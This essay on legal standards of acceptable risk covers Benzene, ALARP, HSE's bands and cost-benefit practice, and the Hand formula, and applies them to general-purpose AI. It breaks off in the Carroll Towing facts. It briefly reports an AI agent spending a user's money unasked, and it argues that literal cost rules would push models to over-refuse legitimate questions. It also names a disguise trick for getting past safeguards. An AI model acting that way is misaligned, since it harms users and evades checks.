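# Legal definitions of acceptable risk and what they offer for defining safe AI

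## What the law means by safe, and why general-purpose AI is hard to fit

In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled in Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute, known as the Benzene decision, that a workplace can be legally safe and still carry some risk. The Court partly answered a question that AI developers now also face, which is how much risk may remain in something we call safe. The risk that remains after safety measures is called residual risk, and it is acceptable where the law allows an activity or product despite it.

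Benzene is in motor fuel and many solvents, and heavy exposure to it causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had not found that exposure at ten parts per million had ever caused leukaemia. It reasoned that nobody can establish a safe dose of any carcinogen, so the limit for every carcinogen should be as low as industry can achieve and still survive. Four justices rejected this reasoning. The statute referred to "safe or healthful employment", and they wrote that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free". In their view, a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm, and OSHA had to find such a risk before it could set a limit. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different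 reason, that Congress had given the agency no indication of how safe a workplace had to be. The other four justices dissented.

Congress had run into the same problem while writing the statute. An early version of the bill required that no employee suffer "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked what that would mean for a workplace in Florida with mosquitoes, and Congress changed "any" to "material".

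Three of the justices gave two examples to show how big a significant risk is. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal, a reasonable person might well think the risk significant and do something about it. Those figures are a factor of a million apart, and the justices left OSHA to choose a point between them. However, the first is the risk of a single drink and the second is the risk of a habit. Someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for seventy years takes about 200,000 drinks, so one in a billion per drink comes to roughly one in 5,000 over a lifetime, which is about a fifth of the petrol vapour risk. Whether a risk seems acceptable can depend on whether it is counted per use or over a lifetime,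 and this matters for a product that people use billions of times.

The decision left open whether OSHA must also weigh the cost of a limit against its benefits. A year later, the US Supreme Court took up that question in a case about cotton dust and upheld limits that OSHA had set without weighing the two. So even under one statute, deciding whether a risk is significant is separate from deciding how much anyone must spend to reduce it.

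Engineers work with much the same idea of safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), the ISO/IEC international standards guide better known as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". This definition sets no numerical limit, and it is a little circular because a thing is safe when its residual risk is acceptable. The hard part is deciding who accepts the risk and why. Guide 51 also advises against the word "safe" where a more descriptive word will do, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers take "safe" to mean free of all risk. It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but British regulators reserve "tolerable" for a risk that people bear only for its benefits and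 that someone keeps under review.

### Rules before harm, liability after it

The law can apply a safety standard before or after harm occurs. Regulation applies it before, by requiring a firm to meet the standard in order to carry on an activity. Liability applies it afterwards, when an injured person asks a court to make the firm pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine which approach suits a given risk better: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

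Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the trade-off into algebra. Let a firm spend *x* on care, let *p(x)* be the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and let *h* be the harm that an accident would do. Society does best if the firm minimises

*x + p(x)h*.

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else,

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

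where *q* is the probability that victims sue and *y* is everything the firm owns. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Take a firm with $1 billion in assets that could do $20 billion of harm and has an even chance of escaping suit. It will take precautions as though the harm were $500 million.

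Regulation avoids that problem but has another. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it must set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the less dangerous firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Using regulation and liability together is usually best. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it for fear of being sued. But if firms are so unlikely to pay damages that liability hardly affects their behavior, the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

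By this reasoning, AI gives grounds for both liability and regulation. Much of the technical expertise sits inside a few companies, which favours liability. But some of the harms feared from AI, such as a biological attack, could exceed what any company owns, which favours regulation. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a problem that the basic model leaves out. Liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models, since claimants can use what they find, even though society depends on developers to find those risks. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, as the main basis for suing AI developers, but still concludes that rules that apply before harm occurs are urgent.

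The two systems also differ in who judges and who must prove what. Under regulation, a legislature or an agency usually sets the standard, and courts check its work. In the Benzene case, the justices who gave the two odds said OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could err towards protection where reputable science supported its assumptions. The US Supreme Court noted, though, that Congress has sometimes reversed the burden for toxic substances and made a rule's opponents prove that the substance is safe. Where nobody can measure a risk well, whoever carries the burden of proof will often lose. European law may leave the first judgement to the manufacturer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, found that drafts of the AI Act made self-certification the default, against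 standards written largely by private standards bodies.

Under liability law, a judge or jury decides each case after an injury has happened. A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but someone who sues over a product must still show that it was defective and caused the harm. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today, because state courts have not settled whether software is a product.

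### Four ways to draw the line

Regulators and courts have drawn the line around acceptable risk in four main ways.

- Practicability: under the British duty to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which goes back to Edwards v National Coal Board, a firm must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth.
- Reasonable care: in negligence, by the formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in United States v. Carroll Towing, a person owes a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss.
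- Risk against benefit: under one of the two tests in the California case Barker v. Lull Engineering, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.
- Expectation: under the other Barker test, and under Europe's product liability law, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary users, or the public, may expect.

These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same product. A cheap ladder that everyone knows is wobbly may be as safe as people expect, but its risks may still outweigh its benefits.

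Numerical limits can support any of the four. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company decides in advance which safeguards it must apply if a model can do some dangerous thing. A capability is easier to test than a probability of death, but it shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and what other obstacles they would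 face.

The other common aid is comparison with a baseline, which may be a human doing the same job, such as a careful driver, or a product already on the market. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "on the whole at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers often speak of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline varies and may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. They warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten models could be about 2.6 times what it was.

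### How developers make and release a general-purpose model

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the function. Developers of modern AI instead choose a general structure, collect a huge amount of text, and start with a large array of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. A learning algorithm gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After many repetitions, the model can predict text well, but it cannot do anything else.

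Further training makes the model useful. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, reward the kinds of answer people prefer, and, for mathematics and code, reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct solutions. They can also train it to refuse certain requests. They then add software around the model, including a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and tools such as a web browser. Tools let the model work as an agent that carries out plans on a computer. Developers know how they built the system, but they often cannot explain why the model did a particular thing, because its weights remain largely opaque. This will matter wherever a court needs to identify a model's "design".

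Developers release models in two main ways. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights, and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a user, or change the model later. Other firms can build products on the model and sometimes fine-tune their own versions. In an open release, the developer posts the weights on the internet, where anyone can copy them and, with modest skill, remove the safeguards. Nobody can undo an open release, but it also has safety benefits because outside researchers can study the weights directly. Developers also use models inside their own companies, sometimes before any release, and the models can do harm there too.

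### Four features of open-ended capability

General-purpose AI is a model, or a system built on one, that can do many kinds of task. Its capabilities are open-ended, so there is no complete list of what it can do or what people will do with it. Four features make the legal tests hard to apply: the model has no fixed use, people discover some of its abilities only after release, much of its harm comes through other people's choices, and one flaw repeats across millions of users.

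General-purpose AI has no fixed use, which is a problem because safety assessment normally starts from use. ISO/IEC tell assessors to identify the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then the resulting hazards, and to reduce each risk until it is tolerable. This is manageable for a ladder, and even for a kitchen knife, which has many uses but few hazards, all of them well known. A general-purpose model may write a contract, comfort a teenager and search a program for security holes, and each use has its own hazards and can harm different people. It is also hard to define the boundaries of the system being assessed because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, other firms adapt models and embed them in their own products, so the same firm is the user of one system and the producer of the next.

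Even when a developer has foreseen a use, its assessment can be undermined by abilities discovered later. A little fine-tuning or extra software can make a model much better at a task, and Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of drawing out an ability may become evident only after the model is in public hands. A developer can therefore test honestly and still miss something important. ISO/IEC defines safe as protected from "recognized hazards", but nobody has recognised this hazard yet. The Benzene approach offers a partial answer. The justices who set out OSHA's burden of proof added that the agency could keep monitoring workers exposed to less than the limit, and tighten the limit if its assumptions turned out wrong. A developer can similarly monitor and correct a closed model. If the model is open, the developer can still learn that its assumptions were wrong, but it cannot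 correct the copies other people hold.

The third difficulty is about responsibility as much as risk. A model can go wrong by itself, as when an OpenAI agent spent $31 of a user's money on eggs without being told to. But often the injury also depends on what someone else does. A criminal asks for help with an attack, another company removes a safeguard, or a vulnerable user acts on what a chatbot wrote. The developer can influence these decisions but can't easily estimate how likely they are to lead to harm. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point. The same ability may also help people defend against an attack. Ramakrishnan argues that developers don't receive all of these wider benefits, so making them pay for every misuse could lead them to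 withhold useful abilities.

A fault in a model can affect far more people than a careless doctor can, because every user depends on the same weights. If a dangerous fault appears in one conversation in ten million, and the service handles a billion conversations a day, the fault will appear a hundred times a day even though the average user will never see it. As with the glass of chlorinated water, whether this risk counts as tiny depends on whether one measures it per conversation or per year. Shared weights also have an advantage if the model is closed, because a single correction can reach everybody at once. After an open release, each person who holds a copy has to decide whether to replace it.

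## Edwards v National Coal Board and the British duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable

British law's rule on how much risk may remain comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner named Edwards died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines. The Board had put timber supports along only half of that stretch of roadway.

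Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the widow did not have to prove that the Board had been careless. According to CASCAIDr (2017), a legal advice charity, a mine owner had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that the sides of the roadway had looked very strong, with no sign of a hidden flaw. It also argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

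The second argument failed because the Board had not priced the work it was required to do. It had to support only the roadways that needed it, and it had never worked out which those were. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the size of the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

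The word "gross" makes the rule stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If a precaution costs £50,000 and would prevent £20,000 of expected harm, the Hand formula in American negligence law would let the owner refuse it. Under Edwards, the owner would probably have to pay for it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

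### From the mines to every workplace

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the rule to nearly all work in Britain. An employer must protect its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" and owes a similar duty to anyone else its business may put at risk. The main enforcer is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose guide for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, treats the statutory phrase and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as interchangeable. The Act defines neither. The trade magazine SHP, in *Legislation and proportionality*, complains that clear case law is lacking too, so HSE still relies on Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*.

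Section 40 of the Act applies the mine owner's burden of proof in criminal trials. Once the prosecution shows that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This is unusual in a criminal trial, and in 2002 an employer argued that it breached the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed in R v Davies, partly because the employer is the one who knows what precautions were open to it. Shavell's point about who holds the information applies here. If the firm knows most about the risk, making the firm explain itself is easier than making an outsider find out.

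Prosecutors also do not have to wait for someone to get hurt. In a case about the Science Museum in London, the courts held that "risk" in this part of the Act means a possibility of danger. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, tells its inspectors that a possibility of danger is enough, provided the harm is reasonably foreseeable. ONR also disregards whether an operator can afford a precaution, so a small firm with little cash has the same duty as a large one.

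The European Commission argued that the British rule was too lenient because a European directive gave employers an absolute duty to ensure safety, which the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" weakened. In June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case, Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05). It held that the directive did not oblige member states to make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording failed to meet the directive's requirements. A related dispute later arose over the EU AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal required firms to reduce risks "as far as possible", but the final Act changed this to "as far as technically feasible".

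The duty also changes with what people know. According to the safety software firm Notify Technology, the UK Supreme Court held in Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011) that "safe" is a relative concept, which courts must judge by the general knowledge and standards of the time. Later scientific findings therefore don't make an employer guilty in hindsight, but employers must update their precautions as knowledge advances.

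### HSE's three bands

Edwards sets the point at which a firm may stop spending on safety, but it sets no upper limit on risk. A very dangerous activity could therefore pass the test if every further precaution were extremely expensive. HSE filled this gap with a framework that it first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended to other hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

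The framework has three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases such as emergency services saving lives. Risks in the middle band are tolerable, meaning that people bear them for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, provided that someone has assessed them properly, keeps them ALARP and reviews them from time to time. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually press for further reductions. The legal duty applies in all three bands, so even in the bottom one a firm must take a cheap precaution that works.

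HSE set the limit on the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It considered a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE compared this with the background chance of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), still gives all three thresholds.

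HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". HSE meant them for the activities that are hardest to control, and the risks in most industries are far lower. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers.

A low risk per person can also mean many deaths in a large population. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year. That rate is under the broadly acceptable line, but in a population of some 57 million it meant about 38 deaths a year. Some of the victims were young tenants whose landlords had skipped a simple safety check. People were rightly angry, so HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. A product with a billion users could cause a thousand deaths a year without crossing the same line.

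HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident at a single major industrial site that could kill 50 people or more is intolerable if HSE expects it more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of oil and gas installations stood close to people's homes. Experts estimated the risk there, Parliament discussed it, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even a burst dam or a crush at a football ground.

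### Why good practice comes before calculation

Most firms never do Asquith's calculation, and HSE does not want them to. An inspector first checks whether the firm follows good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case. They may be in an official code, a standard from a body such as ISO, or guidance agreed by a trade federation. Unwritten standards also count if the industry's custom is definite enough. Good practice is the legal minimum, and HSE distinguishes it from "best practice", which usually goes beyond what the law requires.

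Good practice saves time, but it comes before calculation mainly because calculation is easy to abuse. A factory owner could work out that a worker spends only two minutes a day near a machine's moving parts, multiply by a small probability, and conclude that a guard is not worth the money. HSE does not allow this. If good practice requires a guard, the owner has to fit one, however short the exposure. A firm may do something different only if it can show that its own method protects people at least as well. In HSE's view, the risk has already been weighed against the cost, in discussion with employers, unions and specialists, and a firm should not redo that work whenever its own calculation favours a different answer.

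HSE recognises a practice only if it takes account of the risk to individuals and to society and has a clear scope. It is not enough that firms follow it. As far as possible, the practice should remove the hazard or control it physically at the source rather than rely on procedures that people must remember to follow. HSE also warns its inspectors not to assume that everyone must meet a very high standard just because a few firms have adopted it.

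For hazards that could kill large numbers of people, good practice may not be enough. The firm must then ask what else would reduce the risk, and do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Where the potential consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure.

### Pricing an explosion

When good practice doesn't settle what is reasonably practicable, HSE may expect a calculation. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a surviving draft of HSE's checklist for inspectors, includes a worked example of how much a company should spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The plant has 25 years left to run. An explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200, and analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year.

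The draft values a prevented death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight one at £11,000. These figures came from surveys of what people would pay for safer roads. One explosion would therefore do £25 million, £5.6 million and £2.2 million of harm, or £32.8 million in all. Multiplying by the yearly probability and by 25 years gives

*£32,800,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £8,200*.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend up to £8,200. To apply Edwards, it multiplies this by a disproportion factor that reflects how bad the accident would be. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

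The sum for protecting 20 lives is only £82,000 because the explosion is already very unlikely. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000 a year, the same reasoning would give £8.2 million.

The courts did not set the factor of 10. HSE acknowledges that no court has explained how to decide when a disproportion becomes gross, and it has no formula of its own. In its 1987 evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its nuclear inspectors used that evidence as their starting point. The pipeline operators' association now recommends 10 throughout and values a prevented death at about £2.5 million. Raising the factor with the risk reflects the court's statement in Edwards that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

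Several smaller rules also favour safety. A firm that must halt production to fit a safety device can count only the production it loses, not oil that it can extract later. It must subtract any savings that the device brings. It must also test how much the result depends on its assumptions. If an input might be wrong by a factor of three, a result that exceeds the threshold by less than that factor will not persuade HSE. The calculation alone can never decide whether a risk is low enough, and it cannot excuse poor engineering.

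Under the checklist, the firm may count only costs that it bears itself, and must leave out costs to the public. This rule matters more for AI than for a chemical plant, where few outsiders lose anything when the plant fits a better valve. When an AI developer trains a model to refuse questions about viruses, much of the loss falls on students and doctors who had good reasons to ask. That loss would count only so far as it reduced the developer's revenue, so developers who applied the rule literally would tend to make their models refuse too much.

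### Safety cases and very small numbers

In the most hazardous industries, firms must show that they have met the duty before they start. According to ONR, the operator of a nuclear site must justify what it wants to do with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim, such as that a reactor will shut down safely after losing power, depends on smaller claims, which are supported by test results and calculations. The regulator looks for weak points in the argument and withholds permission if it finds a serious one, but it does not prescribe the design.

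Britain has also used this method for spaceflight, a much younger industry. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a company that wants to launch a rocket must show in a safety case that its risks are ALARP. The regulator separately decides whether the remaining risk to people on the ground is acceptable, so a company that has done everything reasonably practicable may still not get a licence.

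A safety case can support very low failure rates if engineers can analyse the system part by part. Aviation, for example, limits each possible catastrophic failure to one in a billion flight-hours. Experience suggested about one serious accident in a million flight-hours, roughly a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's own systems, so regulators set a target of one in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the target equally among them. Engineers check a new aircraft against the limit by measuring how often each pump or computer fails and combining the results, instead of flying it for a billion hours. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

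That calculation assumes the two computers are independent. If both run the same software, one bug can disable them together, and the calculated figure no longer holds. Under ONR's assessment principles, an operator should therefore not generally claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands where a common cause could defeat several safeguards at once, and even that figure is meant for simple systems.

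Some critics think ALARP already demands too much. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that Britain lowered its target radiation doses in 2006 because average doses in the industry had been falling, although estimates of how dangerous radiation is had barely changed. A review of nuclear regulation considered setting a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred directions on what is tolerable. In November 2025 the UK government's *Nuclear industry principles* urged a more consistent and proportionate approach without changing the legal duties. The critics are right that good performance can lead to stricter standards, though HSE tells its own inspectors that ALARP does not mean raising standards forever.

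### Employers who use AI and companies that make it

The duty already covers AI at work. HSE says it expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and to reduce the risks, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. Australia's states have similar laws. The New South Wales statute, available from the legal database AustLII, requires a business to consider the likelihood and severity of harm, what it knows or ought to know, and what precautions exist. The business may consider cost only after that, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In 2025 the state government proposed a more specific duty for businesses that allocate work by algorithm or AI.

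These cases fit the old law quite well. If software sets the pace in a warehouse, an inspector can see who does the work and how they might get hurt. The employer has chosen one use for the system, so the assessment can start from that use.

It is harder to apply the duty to the company that made the model. The 1974 Act might cover a developer based in Britain, since its business may expose the public to risk, but such a prosecution would be novel. HSE limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable risks that the firm is in a position to eliminate or control. A railway, for example, need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into their cars, where more of them would die. A developer would have a weaker case for calling a criminal's choices beyond its control, because it can refuse the criminal's request, close the account or decline to release the model. It gives up most of these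 powers if it publishes the weights, so the decision to publish is the one it would have to justify.

Another of HSE's methods is easier to apply to AI. HSE assesses the risk from a nuclear plant by imagining extreme cases rather than an average neighbour: a child who never leaves the nearest house, a person who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as anyone plausibly could, and someone who stands in the worst place throughout an accident. If the precautions protect these people, they should protect everyone else. A chatbot developer could imagine a depressed fifteen-year-old who talks to the model for six hours every night. The developer would only need to consider whom the model could harm most, not list everything it can do.

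### Risk thresholds for AI models

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether AI developers should set numerical limits on risk like HSE's. At the time, companies had begun to define dangerous capabilities, but none seemed to have stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the wording let them define these by capabilities or by estimates of risk.

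Koessler and colleagues thought that risk thresholds were better in principle, because a company that fixes its limit in advance cannot decide that the risk is acceptable after all when it sees an exciting new model. But the risk from AI is extremely hard to estimate, and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model the path from the AI system to the harm and work out which capability would take the risk over the limit. In daily decisions, the company relies mostly on the capability threshold.

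The indirect route is sensible, but it still depends on a number that is hard to measure. Suppose we accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that someone carries out a biological attack with a model's help, and suppose that 50 people a year make a serious attempt. Then the model may raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 500,000. No experiment with a few hundred volunteers could detect so small a difference. The company will have to use a much cruder test, such as whether the model noticeably helps novices, and hope it is strict enough.

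Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds. Some critics object that such frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A company that releases a model because it passed its tests is acting as though the remaining chance of disaster were tiny, even if it never states a figure. To justify that, the company would need to be confident that the tests reveal what the model can do, that its safeguards will hold, and that it has thought of the important dangers. This objection is largely right about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show that the risks are high.

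### A limit for a million deaths

How small would the chance have to be? HSE's criterion for large accidents gives one way to guess. Fifty deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If we hold this product constant, the permitted frequency falls in step with the number of deaths:

*permitted frequency = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths*.

An accident that killed 20 people, as in the chemical-plant example, would have a limit of 1 in 2,000 a year. The explosion in that example was fifty times less likely. For a million deaths, the limit is 1 in 100 million a year. Some regulators think that society minds one large disaster more than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for chemical sites, where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The table applies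 both slopes, starting from HSE's limit for 50 deaths.

| Deaths in one event | Constant expected deaths | Steeper, Dutch-style slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20 billion a year |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 2 trillion a year |

HSE did not intend its criterion for this range. It took the figure from oil and gas installations beside the Thames, and doubted whether it would work even for a burst dam. The two slopes agree at 50 deaths but differ by a factor of 20,000 at a million, which is a good reason not to treat either answer as the legal standard for AI. Still, anyone who wants to permit a much higher frequency should explain why software that could kill a million people should meet a weaker standard per death than a refinery that could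 kill 50.

No plausible amount of experience could show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100 million a year. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* years of observation, we can be 95% confident that its yearly rate is below 3/*n*. At that confidence, we would need 300 million years without an event to show that the model meets the limit. Running many copies of the model would not help much, because they share the same weights and face the same attackers.

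The aviation method does not work either, at least not yet. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the answers and monitors accounts, and each safeguard fails against one determined attacker in a hundred. If the failures were independent, only one attacker in a million would get through. But someone who learns to disguise a question about viruses as coursework may get past both the model and the filter with the same trick. Unlike faulty mechanical parts, attackers also try again and tell each other what worked.

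A developer may be able to argue instead that the model is not capable of the harm. If a model cannot write a correct laboratory protocol, the developer does not have to estimate how many terrorists would ask for one. This was probably the best safety case for early models. It gets weaker as models improve, and it never covered abilities that nobody had thought to test. Once a model can give novices meaningful help with biological threats, as OpenAI reported of one of its models in June 2026, the safety case has to rely on safeguards.

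If the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE's procedure is to assume that it will happen and concentrate on its consequences. If the consequences are uncertain too, assessors assign some to the hazard. The pipeline operators' association adds that uncertainty about a precaution's benefit is not a sufficient reason to leave it out. Under this approach, an AI developer could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody has proved the danger.

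The cost-benefit calculation shows why some such procedure is necessary. At £2.5 million a life, preventing a million deaths is worth £2.5 trillion. If the yearly chance of those deaths is 1 in 100 million, removing the risk is worth £25,000 a year, or £250,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. With the same factor, the figure rises to £2.5 billion a year if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Thoughtful people disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by more than a factor of 10,000, so the calculation can justify almost any safety budget.

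HSE's approach to uncertainty could lead to a ban. HSE places an activity in the top band if the risk is so high, and control inherently so difficult, that nobody can find measures they would be confident in. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it caused cancer and easily turned to vapour, which made exposure very hard to control. HSE noted that such cases are rare because technology can now control most risks. In AI, the clearest candidate for a ban would be the open release of a model that could give real help with a mass-casualty weapon, since nobody can undo an open release. The case for banning a closed model with the same ability is weaker, but depends on how well its safeguards work and whether its weights are secure against theft.

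### Good practice in a field a few years old

If the numbers are so unreliable, developers might do better to start with good practice, as HSE does. When a new technology has no good practice of its own, HSE instructs the firm to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, then ask what else it can do, with a presumption that it will do it.

More existing good practice applies to AI than one might expect. Banks and defence contractors know a lot about protecting valuable files, and model weights are files. Laboratories have long experience of deciding who may handle dangerous organisms. Programmers know how to limit what software may do on a computer, and the same methods apply equally to AI agents. The newness of the field would therefore be a poor excuse for a developer that neglected these practices.

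Practices specific to AI are less settled. Leading developers commonly test for dangerous capabilities before release, train models to refuse some requests and watch for misuse, but it is much less clear how much testing is enough or who should do it. HSE prefers removing hazards at the source, which gives some guidance. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is closer to removing the hazard, while a usage policy that forbids building weapons is a procedure that the people it is aimed at will ignore. By HSE's criteria, a developer should try leaving out the material before relying on the policy, unless doing so would not work or the loss to legitimate research would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

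Britain has regulated a young and worrying technology this way before. Its rules on genetically modified micro-organisms, which HSE described in 2001, require laboratories to apply accepted good practice in step with evolving scientific knowledge. The regulations list 14 general principles and leave the details open to change. An equivalent for AI would have to change faster, because a filter that stops today's attacks may be useless in six months, while a guard on a machine may be good practice for decades. It would therefore rely heavily on the duty to review.

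It would also need someone to decide what qualifies. HSE consults employers and unions but makes the final judgement itself, and an industry cannot make a practice lawful by adopting it. Frontier developers have written their own safety frameworks, and no British regulator has the job of accepting or rejecting them. A developer can show that it does what its competitors do, as the Coal Board probably could have in 1949, but that doesn't show that the practice is adequate.

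## United States v. Carroll Towing and reasonable care in negligence

On 4 January 1944 the barge Anna C sank in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour that belonged to the United States. The resulting lawsuit, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reached the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In the court's 1947 decision, Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known formula in American negligence law.

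The barge Anna C was moored at the end of a Manhattan pier, with five other barges tied to it and extending into the river. A tug called the Carroll came to collect a nearby barge. A deckhand and a harbour master from the tug checked the mooring lines and adjusted them until they were satisfied, but the lines gave way almost at once. All six barges drifted downriver, and the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the bottom of the barge's hull. Nobody noticed the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and stayed away for twenty-one hours. He later made up a story to explain his absence. Two tugs close by had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if their crews had known it was leaking.

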